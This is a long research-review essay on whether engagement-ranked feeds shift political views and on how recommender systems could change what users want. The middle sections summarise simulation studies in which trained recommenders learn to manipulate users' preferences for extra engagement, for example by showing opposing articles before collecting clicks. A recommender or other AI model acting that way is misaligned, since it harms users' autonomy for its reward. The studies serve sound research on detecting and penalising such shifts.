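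Gauthier and colleagues combined all the questions about policy and current events into one index. Switching the ranking on moved this index 0.12 standard deviations to the right. If the answers followed a bell curve, the average person who switched would be to the right of about 55 percent of those who didn't. This shift is small for one person but fairly large for seven weeks with a different feed setting. Neither switching the ranking on nor switching it off affected party identification or affective polarization, and the estimates for both outcomes are very close to zero.

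The ranked feed contained more conservative posts than the chronological one (17.1 percent versus 14.6) and slightly more liberal ones (33.0 percent versus 32.0). The mix of sources changed more, with posts from news organizations falling from 26.7 to 11.3 percent of the feed and posts from political activists rising from 21.5 to 27.3 percent. People who turned the ranking on may have changed their views on Ukraine because they read more conservative activists, because they read less news, or both, and the experiment can't separate these causes.

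Engagement ranking does not necessarily favour the right. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi describes users' shift towards conservative positions as a by-product of ranking by attention. On this view, the political posts that held attention on X in 2023 happened to be conservative, whereas left-leaning news draws more engagement on Bluesky.

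### Why turning it off did nothing

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to changes in which accounts people follow. The ranked feed shows users posts by activists they don't follow, and some users then follow those activists. If these users later return to the chronological feed, they still see the activists' posts there.

The data support several steps of this explanation. People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially those of activists. The researchers calculated that, at the end of the experiment, a chronological feed would have shown these people about 60 percent more posts by conservative accounts than appeared in the feeds of people who had never switched. People who turned the ranking off didn't change the kinds of accounts they followed. The same process could explain the Meta result, since the people whom Guess and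 colleagues moved to a chronological feed had chosen their friends and pages during years of using a ranked one.

The table also shows that, after seven weeks, people who had switched to the ranked feed gave much the same answers as people who had used it all along. One would expect this if the ranking had already shifted its regular users' attitudes by about as much before the experiment began.

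But the explanation combines what happened to one group when it gained the ranking with what happened to another when it lost it, and nobody in the experiment went through both changes. The groups also differed from the start. Because the ranked feed is X's default, everyone who started on the chronological feed had chosen it. They were older on average, more often white and college-educated, and more likely to use X for news. Adjusting for these differences didn't change the results, but people who choose a chronological feed may also respond differently to a ranked one for reasons the survey didn't measure.

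Another difficulty is that many of the chronological users had probably used the ranked feed, which is the default, before leaving it. If its effects persist through the accounts people follow, these users should have kept some of those effects, so the experiment should have changed less. Perhaps they left early, or perhaps the ranking had changed since they left; Elon Musk had bought the company less than a year before the experiment.

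New follows probably explain only part of the persistence. The share of people following any conservative account rose by 3.7 percentage points, while the share with a negative view of Ukraine's president rose by 7.4. However, people who already followed such accounts may have added more of them. An experiment that turned the ranking on for two months and off for the next six would settle much of this question.

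The main result is also limited because it comes from only 1,206 people who began on the chronological feed, on one platform in one summer. Republicans' and independents' views seem to have shifted while Democrats' largely did not, but the sample is too small to be sure. Even so, this is the best evidence that the ranking a platform actually used changed people's political opinions.

### Re-ranking hostile posts

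*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025) reports an experiment on X in the summer of 2024 that did change affective polarization. The researchers left X's ranking in place and moved only hostile political posts. Participants installed a browser extension that sent each "For You" feed to a language model, which checked political posts for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices or political violence, and opposition to cooperation between the parties. A post with at least four of these features counted as hostile. About one post in ten met this threshold, or roughly 17 a day for the average participant.

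After three days with normal feeds, participants entered one of two parallel week-long experiments. In one, with 727 people, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feeds of a random half. In the other, with 529 people, it added hostile posts that agreed with the reader's politics. The remaining participants in each experiment kept their normal feeds. Everyone rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm).

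| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.2 to 4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |
| Anger while using the feed (0 to 100) | −5.1 | +5.1 |

Each effect on warmth is only just statistically significant. The two effects are more convincing together, because two separate experiments shifted warmth in opposite directions by similar amounts. Most participants noticed no difference in their feeds, so they probably weren't giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

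A 23 percent increase in hostile posts had as much effect as a 91 percent reduction, which is odd. If feelings changed in proportion to the number of hostile posts, the increase should have cooled them by only about half a degree. The confidence interval includes that figure, so the true effect of adding hostile posts may be well below 2.5 degrees. The added posts may also have had a stronger effect per post, since they all took the reader's side.

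Piccardi and colleagues compare the shifts to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarization. The comparison may overstate the effect, because the long-term rise lasted and nobody knows whether these shifts did. The researchers asked about warmth the day after the experiment ended, when the differences in anger and sadness that people had reported inside the feed were no longer significant.

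There are two main reasons why this experiment found an effect where Guess and colleagues found none. The first is that a chronological feed changes many things at once, and some of the changes may cancel out. On Facebook it reduced incivility, which should have warmed people towards the other party, but it also showed them more politics and more untrustworthy content, which may have cooled them. Piccardi and colleagues changed little except the hostile posts. An expert quoted by Science Media Centre Spain similarly says that changing the political mix of a feed often does little, while reducing animosity has a measurable effect. The second reason is that Piccardi and colleagues admitted only people whose feeds were at least 5 percent political, and ran the experiment on a more political platform.

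The result is harder to reconcile with the null result on X. The 2023 audit by Milli and colleagues found that X's ranking increased the hostility toward the other political side in users' feeds. If hostile posts make people feel colder toward that side, turning the ranking on should have increased affective polarization, but Gauthier and colleagues found no increase. Perhaps the extra hostility was too diluted to have an effect, since the ranked feed also contained more entertainment.

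Piccardi and colleagues' experiment shows that a feed can change how people feel about the other party, but not that X's normal ranking does so. The researchers suspect that engagement ranking already amplifies hostile posts, because political posts in their data drew more engagement than other posts. However, hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones.

The re-ranking also had no significant effect on how much people used X or how often they reposted or liked posts. This matters for the fourth premise, which is about selection by engagement. If the result holds up in bigger samples, a platform could reduce hostile posts with little loss of engagement.

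### YouTube recommendations

Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested the effects of YouTube's recommendations in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*. They built an imitation of the site and ran four experiments on it with 8,883 people. In three of them, participants watched a video about gun control or the minimum wage, then chose up to four more from lists of recommendations taken from YouTube. Some participants saw lists with two videos on each side of the issue, while the others saw lists in which three of the four videos agreed with the one they had just watched.

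The slanted lists changed what people watched, but almost none of the tests found a change in their opinions. The two exceptions were in the same minimum-wage experiment, where slanted lists moved conservatives 0.03 to the right on a scale from 0 to 1, and moved moderates who had started with a conservative video by 0.05. The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole" idea by assigning some people a sequence of increasingly extreme videos and others a sequence that stayed at the same level. It found no substantial effect on attitudes either.

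Liu and colleagues argue that a single session can be long enough to change people's opinions. Their sessions averaged 23 minutes, while the median persuasion experiment they reviewed exposed people to its material for 101 seconds, and many such experiments find effects. In their own data, moderates who started with a liberal video ended up with different opinions from those who started with a conservative one, so the videos could persuade people and the survey could detect it.

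A better explanation for the null result is that the slanted recommendations didn't change people's viewing much. Among liberals and conservatives, they raised the share of chosen videos that agreed with the viewer by 6 to 12 percentage points. Each person chose four videos, so that is about a quarter to a half of one video per person. People also preferred their own side whichever lists they saw. Such a small change in viewing probably won't have much effect in one evening. The experiment can't show what happens when a recommender makes such a change every evening for years, or how it affects the few people who might be especially susceptible.

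The YouTube data gave little support to the rabbit-hole idea. Recommendations that followed extreme videos were slightly more moderate than the videos themselves. But YouTube had changed its algorithm in 2019 after criticism, and Liu and colleagues began collecting data in 2021, so earlier viewers may have received different recommendations.

### Trends in different countries

Polarization has fallen in some countries where people adopted feeds, which is evidence against feeds being a main cause. *Cross-Country Trends in Affective Polarization*, by Boxell, Gentzkow and Shapiro, combines 149 surveys from twelve wealthy democracies going back to about 1980. In the United States, people rated their own party 27 points warmer than the other in 1978 and 56 points warmer in 2020, the largest increase of the twelve. Polarization rose less in Switzerland, France, Denmark, Canada and New Zealand,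 and fell in Japan, Australia, Britain, Norway, Sweden and Germany.

Internet use grew in all twelve countries. In the 2020 version of the paper, which covered nine countries, Boxell and colleagues concluded that the trends were less consistent with the internet as a cause than with causes more particular to the United States, such as partisan cable news and growing racial divisions. In the later version, polarization didn't rise faster in countries where more people got their news online, and if anything the association was negative. Polarization rose faster where politicians had moved further apart and where the non-white share of the population had grown more.

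But most of this period came before ranked feeds, so a fall in polarization in Sweden between the 1980s and the 1990s is no evidence about Facebook. When Boxell and colleagues looked only at the years after 2000, polarization had risen in all of the twelve countries except Britain and Germany. This fits a common cause better, but it doesn't point to feeds in particular, and the trends for several countries rest on only a few surveys. Feeds could also have different effects in different places, for example by increasing polarization only where politics was already hostile. With twelve countries and many possible causes, the comparison can rule out little more than a simple theory in which social media polarizes every country it reaches.

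### The sceptics' case and later results

The best-known sceptical review is *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* (2024), by Budak, Nyhan and colleagues. They argue that research doesn't support three claims made by journalists and prominent academics: that the average person sees a lot of false and extremist content, that algorithms are mainly responsible for this, and that social media is a primary cause of problems such as polarization.

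Budak and colleagues have strong evidence on exposure. Around the 2016 election, 1 percent of Twitter users accounted for 80 percent of exposures to links from dubious websites. On YouTube, 0.4 percent of recommendations led to extremist channels. They conclude that demand from a small, motivated audience matters more than algorithms. The 2026 results from Facebook and Instagram strengthen the evidence on exposure, although the two papers aren't fully independent because Brendan Nyhan and Emily Thorson worked on both.

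Relying heavily on the experiment by Guess and colleagues, Budak and colleagues suggested that what people see may reflect their preferences more than it shapes them. Gauthier and colleagues have since weakened this argument by showing that ranking influences whom people choose to follow. Some of what looks like demand may therefore result from earlier recommendations, which makes it hard to separate the effect of people's choices from that of the algorithm.

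Later results on polarization call for a smaller revision. Piccardi and colleagues showed that the content of a feed can affect polarization, but removing nine-tenths of the hostile posts from people's feeds on X warmed their feelings toward the opposing party by only about 2 degrees on a 100-degree scale. On average, Americans rate their own party 56 degrees higher than the other. The result is compatible with the view that social media isn't a primary cause of polarization. Budak and colleagues did not claim that algorithms have no effects, and they allowed that social media might do harm indirectly, for instance by changing how news producers behave.

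The review covers only false and extremist content, whereas Gauthier and colleagues measured the political leaning of posts, not their accuracy. A feed could change people's policy priorities by showing them true stories about crime every day, and for cultural selection that would matter as much as misinformation. Nearly all the review's evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe. Budak and colleagues expect exposure to false and extremist content to be higher in many other countries, where platforms spend less on moderation.

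### What a few weeks can show about years

These experiments measure what happens when one person's feed changes for a few weeks while everyone else's stays the same, but the argument about cultural selection is about nearly everybody having a ranked feed for many years. The results could be very different in that case, because effects on each person may build up over time and people may affect one another.

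How effects build up depends on how fast they fade. Suppose a feed pushes a person's opinions by the same small amount every week, and a fixed share r of the accumulated effect survives from each week to the next. After n weeks:

total effect = weekly push × (1 − rⁿ) / (1 − r)

The table shows two invented cases that both match the shift of 0.12 standard deviations that Gauthier and colleagues found after seven weeks.

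| Effect lost each week | Weekly push | After 7 weeks | After 1 year | Long-run limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.023 | 0.12 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| 1% | 0.018 | 0.12 | 0.72 | 1.77 |

A seven-week experiment can't show whether the ranking shifts people's opinions slightly and then has no further effect, or eventually transforms them. After a year, the effect in the second case is three times as large. Budak and colleagues cite research in which effects on attitudes fade quickly, which supports the smaller figures. But people keep seeing similar posts from the accounts they follow, which makes the larger figures more likely.

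The experiment on X suggests that the effect levels off early. If it had kept growing for years, long-standing users of the ranked feed should have been far to the right of people who had used it for only seven weeks, but the two groups gave almost the same answers. However, the groups weren't alike to begin with, and X's ranking had probably changed over the years.

People's influence on one another is harder to study. Someone with a chronological feed still talks to friends who use the ranked one, votes for parties that campaign on it and reads newspapers whose reporters use X heavily. The philosopher Belén Laspra, also quoted by Science Media Centre Spain, thinks that small shifts in what X's users consider important can spread to other media this way, although only about a fifth of American adults use the platform. An experiment would miss any such effect, as it would miss the adaptation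 of creators. It could also overestimate the feed's effect, because opponents notice and answer a message that reaches everybody but have no reason to answer one seen by a few thousand volunteers.

Experiments on groups can include the feedback between users that studies of individual feeds leave out. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) describes a model and interactive experiments with hundreds of people, in which each participant's activity changed the rankings that others saw. Rewarding engagement and personalizing the rankings both increased extremism and polarization. However, such experiments resemble years of ordinary life even less than the studies of individual feeds do.

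National trends include the effects that people, parties and newspapers have on one another, but they mix the effects of feeds with those of everything else. They put a loose limit on how much feeds can have increased affective polarization. Germans and Britons use the same platforms as Americans, and affective polarization hasn't trended upward in either country since 2000, so any increase caused by feeds there was small enough for other forces to outweigh. Boxell and colleagues didn't study opinions on policy and current events, so their trends put no comparable limit on how much feeds can have changed those opinions, which did shift when people turned on X's ranking.

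## How a recommender could change what its users want

Suppose someone who never watched opera on a video app is watching a lot of it by the end of the year. In the app's records, recommendations and viewing of opera rose together, but at least three histories could explain this. The person may have loved opera for years, and the system took a while to learn this. They may never have heard any, and discovered with the first clip that they liked it. Or they may have been indifferent to the first clips and grown to like opera through repetition. Only the last is a preference shift, a change in what a user wants that results from what the system showed them.

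Clicks alone can't show whether a recommender changed a user's taste or helped them discover one they already had. Researchers also need a measure of taste from outside the feed, such as ratings of the same clips before and after exposure, and a comparison group whose feeds contained something else. Discovery still matters for cultural selection, because the system influences which of their possible tastes people find out about, but it doesn't raise the same worry about manipulation.

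A large experiment on a Chinese short-video app shows how hard the cases are to separate. For a week in spring 2022, the app tried to get users to go to bed. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it slightly raised the scores of videos in which celebrities urged viewers to sleep. A random tenth of users were eligible, and each got at most one boosted video. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. Night-time use rose 14.75 percent during the campaign and was still 3.6 percent higher eight weeks later.

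Luo and colleagues believe the system had underestimated how much some people already liked celebrity videos, and adjusted their feeds after they responded to a reminder. Feeds did change for weeks after the bonus ended, but the share of celebrity entertainment rose by only 0.6 percent over the following eight weeks, while the share of games rose by 3.9 percent. The researchers say the gains went to categories that celebrity fans also tend to watch. People also played more of what the app recommended in almost every category. Better matching, changed tastes, or a new habit of staying up late would each produce that increase, and nobody asked the users what they liked.

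### Why a system could gain by changing its users

Training a recommender to maximize engagement over many sessions can reward it for changing what its users want, because some tastes lead to more engagement than others. People with strong, predictable tastes are easier to serve, and some interests have more material available. If recommendations can move people towards the tastes that produce more engagement, training will favour sequences of recommendations that do so, even if nobody at the company intends it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell raised this worry in 2019. It doesn't apply to a system that ranks only by the next reaction, because what users want later doesn't affect that system's score.

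A small model shows how it works. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2025), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, analyse a system whose users' preferences move towards whatever it recommends, although the system assumes that they stay fixed. The version here is simpler, and its numbers are invented. A user's preferences are a list of numbers (a vector), one for each topic, and after every round:

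new preferences = (1 − a) × old preferences + a × item shown

The user starts with a preference of 0.70 for gardening and 0.30 for quarrels. A gardening video is (1, 0) and a quarrel video is (0, 1). The pull of each video, a, is 0.2. Engagement with a gardening video equals the user's preference for gardening, but engagement with a quarrel video is 1.5 times the preference for quarrels, because quarrels keep people watching longer. The table compares showing only gardening videos with showing only quarrel videos.

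| Round | Gardening plan: preference for gardening | Gardening plan: total engagement | Quarrel plan: preference for quarrels | Quarrel plan: total engagement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 1.46 | 0.44 | 1.11 |
| 3 | 0.81 | 2.27 | 0.55 | 1.94 |
| 4 | 0.85 | 3.11 | 0.64 | 2.90 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 3.99 | 0.71 | 3.97 |
| 6 | 0.90 | 4.89 | 0.77 | 5.13 |

In round 2 of the quarrel plan, for example, the preference for quarrels is 0.8 × 0.30 + 0.2 = 0.44, which gives engagement of 0.66.

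A one-step system compares 0.70 with 0.45 and shows gardening. The gap then widens, so it never shows a quarrel. A system that adds up six rounds does better with quarrels, because the first five rounds shift the user's tastes. By the sixth, the user prefers quarrels by 0.77 to 0.23. If the pull were 2 percent instead of 20, showing quarrels would take 45 rounds to get ahead, so the argument depends heavily on how easily real tastes move.

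Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) prove a more general version in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. In a simplified setting where preference changes are permanent, a system with a long enough horizon does best by causing a change if the average reward afterward is higher than anything it can get without the change. In the example, the long-run averages are 1.5 per round for quarrels and 1 for gardening.

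The one-step system also changes the user, raising the preference for gardening from 0.70 to 0.90. This is a side effect, since the system has no incentive to change the user. A system built on the assumption that tastes are fixed would record the change as new information about how much the user already loved gardening. Variety limits the effect. If the system showed gardening 80 percent of the time whatever the user did, the preference for it would settle at about 0.80. Lankireddy and colleagues similarly find that algorithms that experiment less and stick more closely to what has worked can polarize users' preferences.

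### What simulated recommenders learned to do

The main studies of whether learning systems would act on this incentive are all simulations. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) first note that an incentive can exist while the system behaves as if it didn't. They call such an incentive hidden and ask which changes to training would reveal it.

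In one of their tests, a program plays a game against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point now but earns a whole point in the next round. The researchers told the program to maximize only the current round's points, so it should never cooperate. Programs trained with ordinary learning algorithms nearly always learned not to. The researchers then added population-based training, which trains many copies side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many programs now learned to cooperate, even though their instructions hadn't changed, because the copies with the best scores tended to be those that had cooperated earlier.

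The researchers got a similar result from a toy news recommender. Its simulated users became more interested in whatever topic it put on top, and those who disliked the top story came back less often. The outer loop made the recommender more accurate, but it also made users' interests drift faster and further and the user base change faster. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, the outer loop caused extra drift only when accuracy was above about 60 percent. Krueger and colleagues built some drift into the simulation, so the finding is that the outer loop increased it. Rotating the programs among different environments, so that none could benefit later from its own earlier actions, largely fixed the problem in the game but didn't work for the news recommender.

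Real platforms also have an outer loop, because companies test versions of their ranking and choose between them. If a company tests several versions for a month and keeps the one whose users come back most, it selects for effects over a month, even if every version predicts only the next click. The strength of this selection depends on how many versions the company tries and how much their effects on users differ.

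In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) wanted to predict preference shifts before a company releases a new recommender. They trained a neural network on records of what simulated users had seen and chosen, to infer each user's preferences and how they would change under a different system. They then compared those changes with two "safe" alternatives, one in which the user keeps their initial preferences and one in which the user develops new preferences while getting random recommendations. The table shows how the same recommendations score by the preferences users ended up with and by those they would have had under each alternative.

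| Recommender | Score by actual preferences (engagement) | Score by initial preferences | Score by preferences under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-horizon | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-horizon with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-horizon system got the most engagement by giving people things that their earlier selves would have scored at about zero. The penalty, which rewarded the system for also scoring well by the standards of the two safe alternatives, prevented most of this. The penalized system got 30 percent less engagement than the long-horizon system, which a company would notice, but only 8 percent less than the one-step system. The researchers describe the loss as slight. The penalized system's high scores in the last two columns are also less impressive than they look, because it was trained on those scores.

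The researchers based their simulated users on an economic theory in which people partly choose preferences that are easy to satisfy, and they made users with certain tastes more predictable. They say they chose a setting in which a long-horizon system would act on its incentive to shift users' preferences. They tested whether their method could detect and limit such shifts, not whether the shifts happen on real platforms.

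*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines a system as exploiting "user tampering" if its recommendations differ from those it would have learned to make in a setting where recommendations didn't affect users' preferences. This definition excludes preference changes that a one-step system causes as a side effect, because the system has to benefit from the change.

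In one simulation, a program made 30 recommendations to each user from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user started with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance for each of the others. Seeing an article from the opposing side made a user more likely to click on articles from their own. The program used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify the user's side. In the second quarter it mostly showed articles from the other side, which few users clicked, and in the second half it returned to the user's own side and collected the extra clicks. It did not use this strategy on the centrist user, because it would have gained no extra clicks.

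A much cruder rule, which picked sources at random for ten recommendations and then stayed with whichever had done best, earned about as many clicks. Kasirzadeh and Evans find this troubling because training kept arriving at the manipulative strategy when a harmless one was nearly as good. The small difference also suggests that a small penalty might be enough to prevent the manipulation. Their simulation assumes that articles from the other side reliably push people further towards their own side. They cite experiments that support this, but on Facebook in 2020, showing people fewer posts from their own side didn't change their attitudes.

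### How far ahead real recommenders look

One-step ranking weakens the incentive to influence users because the system isn't rewarded for future engagement, but it doesn't remove every such incentive. Carroll and colleagues' 2024 paper gives clickbait as an example. A misleading headline gets a click now and reduces the user's trust later, so a one-step system will use it, while a system with a longer horizon could learn to avoid it. This was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons. A longer horizon therefore discourages influence that lowers later engagement, but encourages influence that takes time to increase it.

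One-step scoring still seems to be common. X's published formula, including the 2026 weights, adds up predicted reactions to a single post. The Chinese app in the sleep experiment also ranked videos by a weighted sum of predicted actions such as viewing time, likes and shares. But large platforms have for some years also used long-horizon methods, usually a kind of machine learning called reinforcement learning. Kasirzadeh and Evans cite their adoption at Facebook, and Carroll and colleagues (2022) cite work at YouTube and Meta that improved performance with real users. Stray, Halevy and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta, Google and Spotify, nevertheless wrote in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022) that recommenders struggled with long-term outcomes.

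Public evidence for 2025 and 2026 doesn't settle how much this has changed. X has released more than most platforms, but its published code omits models and settings that could have been tuned to bring users back. Outsiders probably wouldn't learn that a platform had trained its feed on weeks of engagement unless the company said so.

### Experiments on real people's tastes

Very few experiments measure whether a recommender changed what people like. *Assessing the Impact of Music Recommendation Diversity on Listeners* (Porcaro, Gómez and Castillo, 2022) describes one of the closest attempts. The researchers recruited 110 people from Italy, Spain and Portugal, most of whom knew little electronic music, and analysed the answers of 94. After four weeks of observation only, the participants listened to a three-minute mix of electronic music every weekday for four weeks, an hour in total. One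 group got more varied mixes than the other. The researchers asked about the music at the start, every week during the listening period and four weeks after it ended.

The share of people who scored at least 3 out of 5 for openness to listening to electronic music rose from 73 to 86 percent in the group given varied mixes and from 76 to 82 percent in the other. In groups this size, the difference between those increases amounts to a few people. Both groups heard electronic music, so the experiment can't separate the effect of listening from the effect of answering questions about the music for twelve weeks. The participants' unconscious associations with the music, measured separately, became more neutral, and fewer people in the varied group held clearly positive ones. Porcaro and colleagues interpret this as a loss of stereotypes, though extreme scores also tend to move towards the middle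 when people retake a test.

*A survey on the impacts of recommender systems on users* (2024) summarizes a six-week experiment by Liang and Willemsen with Spotify users, who began with either a personalized playlist or a more representative one. Some explored more at first, but the increase faded over the following weeks. This is a reason to doubt the simple model above, in which a taste drifts back only if the system shows something else.

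Beliefs about an item are easier to change than tastes for a whole category. Adomavicius and colleagues, in 2013 work cited by Lankireddy and colleagues, found that the rating a system displays next to an item affects how people rate the item after trying it. People who see a high score report liking it more. The displayed score acts as an anchor when people judge the item, and the effect could wear off by the next day.

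Some experiments are much larger but don't measure taste. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes one on Netflix that ran for five weeks with about a million users in each of eight groups. It made some kinds of title more prominent than others to measure the effect on what people chose to watch. Someone who watches a Korean drama because it is at the top of the screen may like Korean drama no more than before. Likewise, Gauthier and colleagues found that people on X's ranked feed followed new accounts. Those accounts changed what people saw later, whether or not their tastes had changed.

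Researchers can now run such studies cheaply on language models that simulate users. In *SimUSER* (2025), 50 simulated users who got only action and horror films came to rate those genres higher, especially after more than 20 pages of recommendations. But language models are trained on a great deal of text about how people respond to repetition, and the simulated users may be reproducing what that text describes.

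The incentive to change users is well established in theory, but the evidence that recommenders change real tastes is limited to a few small effects measured over weeks. A platform could get much better evidence by giving random groups of users different music for six months, then asking everyone to rate the same unfamiliar songs without telling them where the songs came from.

### Value capture

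Platforms can also change what people want through what the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture, which needs no long-horizon training and hardly needs a recommender. Someone with rich, subtle values enters a setting that offers a simple version of them, usually a number, and that version comes to dominate their reasoning. A person might buy a step counter for their health and end up caring about the step count, or join Twitter to talk with people and learn things and end up chasing likes and retweets.

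A like count leaves out most of what people want from a conversation. A joke that someone forgets within a minute can count as much as an explanation they still think about a year later. Nguyen objects that people who adopt such a number as their goal have stopped working out what matters in their own lives and have accepted a standard that somebody else designed to suit everyone. Games also give players simple goals and points, but players can normally drop those goals when the game ends. Twitter applies similar goals and points to conversations that matter outside Twitter.

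One reply is that simple numbers often help people pursue rich values. A target of 8,000 steps gets a person out of the house when a vague wish to be healthier may not, and shared measures let people compare notes and cooperate. This is a good defence of numbers as tools, but it doesn't cover the kind of case Nguyen has in mind, such as a person with a bad knee who walks in circles round the bedroom at midnight to reach the target.

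Another reply is that people can chase likes without their values having changed. A campaigner may want retweets because they bring in donations, and would switch to another measure if it worked better. The experiments on likes described earlier can't rule this out, because people could have adjusted their posts to get likes for reasons they already had. If value capture is common, people should keep posting what earns likes even when likes no longer bring them anything else, and their stated reasons for posting should have changed since they joined. Researchers could test both predictions by surveying new users and, a year later, hiding the like counts from some of them.

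Value capture matters more to the overall argument than a new taste in music does, because it concerns people's general priorities.

### When is it bad to change what someone wants?

Teachers and friends change what people want all the time, often on purpose, and people are mostly grateful. So it isn't bad in itself to change someone's preferences, or to intend to. Carroll and colleagues (2024) compare eight rules for deciding which preferences an AI system should satisfy when it can also change them, and find faults in all eight. Two of their examples help compare simpler tests based on consent, reflection and reversibility.

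In one example, a system can turn a man called Bob, who never wants to see conspiracy theories, into a conspiracy theorist who always wants to see them. In the other, adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man called Derek badly wants to be a poet but would hate the life if he got it. The table also includes a reluctant child who learns to read.

| Change | Did the person want it beforehand? | Do they approve afterwards? | Can they easily go back? |
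|---|---|---|---|
| Bob becomes a conspiracy theorist | No | Yes | Yes |
| Derek becomes a poet | Yes | No | Probably |
| A child learns to read | No | Yes | No |

Requiring consent protects Bob, but it would also leave the child illiterate. It works badly for any change whose value a person can appreciate only afterwards, which includes much of education. It also gives too much weight to a person's initial preferences. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist, a system that followed those preferences would keep him one. Requiring consent to a kind of influence is more workable than requiring consent to a result. Someone who enrols in a music course has agreed to let the teacher influence their taste without knowing how it will change, but people who open a video app to relax have hardly agreed to such influence.

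Asking people afterwards whether they approve of a change suits education, but it fails completely for Bob, because the system also changed what he approves of. A company that used this test would have a motive to make users approve of how it had changed them.

The reversibility test gives the oddest results. It passes the conspiracy theories, because Bob returns to his old self as soon as the system leaves him alone, and fails literacy, because literacy doesn't reverse. The test is mainly useful for limiting the damage when the other tests give the wrong answer. Rystrøm (2023), in *An Offer you Cannot Refuse?*, tried to measure reversibility in Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018, using an index of how hard it is for users to change their preferences. Among users who did change, the index rose over the two decades. But the data are observational, and the products Amazon sold and the people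 rating books also changed enormously in that time.

Carroll and colleagues propose a stricter rule, under which a system may influence a person only if every version of that person, before and after the influence, would consider the result at least as good as having no system. This rules out what happens to Bob and Derek, but it also rules out most teaching, and in several of the paper's examples the only permissible action is to do nothing.

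The most promising test is still whether people endorse a change once they know how it came about, as suggested earlier for values in general. Adults who learn why their parents made them practise reading seldom wish their parents hadn't. Bob is a harder case because conspiracy theorists are good at explaining away such information, so the test works best while a change is still small. The test also requires the platform to know what it has changed and to tell the user, but most platforms probably can't currently distinguish tastes they created from those users already had.

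## Whether values change as fast as content does

The fifth premise of the argument is that feeds have made cultural change faster. A platform can reorder a feed in under a second, but that doesn't mean people's opinions change that fast, let alone their general priorities. Researchers have found that topics, attitudes and values change at very different rates.

### Topics and songs

Lorenz-Spreen, Mønsted and colleagues (2019), in *Accelerating dynamics of collective attention*, used about 43 billion tweets to identify the 50 most common hashtags in every hour from 2013 to 2016. The average time a hashtag spent in the top 50 fell from 17.5 hours in 2013 to 11.9 hours in 2016. The biggest topics didn't get any bigger, but they peaked and faded sooner. The researchers found the same pattern in a century of phrases from books, four decades of cinema ticket sales, Google searches and Reddit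 comments, but almost none of it in visits to Wikipedia articles or citations of scientific papers, perhaps because popularity matters less there.

They explain the acceleration with a model in which topics compete for a limited amount of attention:

growth of a topic = r × current posts about it × (1 − boredom − competition)

Here r is the rate at which existing posts prompt new ones. Boredom grows with how much people have recently read about the topic, and competition grows with the number of posts about other topics. For a single topic with no competing topics, doubling the rates at which people produce and read posts halves the time the topic takes to rise and fall but doesn't change the height of its peak. In the full model, raising these two rates together was enough to reproduce the changes in the data. On Twitter, the number of tweets with top hashtags rose from two million to four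 million a week over the period.

So in the model, the acceleration comes from the amount of content, and ranking has no role. The dates also count against ranking as the main cause. Twitter added its ranked feed only in 2016, and the acceleration in books began long before anybody had a feed. Ranking may have added to the acceleration since then, for example by getting people to post and read more, but these data can't show that.

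Topics can also turn over quickly while the wider culture hardly changes. In a 2020 study, Ben Lambert, Armand Leroi and colleagues tracked traits of cultural products, such as loud guitars in songs or the length of cars, the way biologists track traits in animal populations. According to Scientific American's *Pop Culture’s Rate of Change May Mirror Organic Evolution*, they used 17,094 American hit songs, 2,210 car models, 2,203 nineteenth-century novels and 170,577 articles from a medical journal. These products evolved about as fast as Darwin's finches and some moths and snails, which biologists had studied because they hoped to see evolution within decades. That is fast for animals but slower than most people expect of pop music. Leroi attributes the slow pace to listeners liking the familiar with a little novelty. Guitar rock, for example, goes out of fashion, sounds fresh again a few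 years later and comes back.

In Inside Science's *Which Evolves Faster, Culture or Biology?* (2020), the anthropologist Charles Perreault objected that the animals in the comparison breed about once a year, so it would be fairer to compare culture with a species that lives as long as humans do. Leroi agreed that even the slowest of the products evolves faster than human biology, and that computers and phones, for which the team had no data, would probably have evolved very fast. A bigger limitation for the fifth premise is that the data end by 2010. They show that before ranked feeds became common, modern culture was more conservative than it looked, but not whether feeds have changed that.

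Perreault's own work gives a reason to be careful with any claim that change has sped up. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) compared 573 rates of change in artefacts such as arrowheads and pots with 503 rates in animals. A typical measurement of an artefact changed by 2.2 percent over one year but by only 42 percent over 1,000 years. If the yearly change had compounded in one direction, the artefact would have ended up billions of times its original size, but many short-term changes reverse. Rates therefore look higher over shorter intervals, and people have more short-interval data about the recent past.

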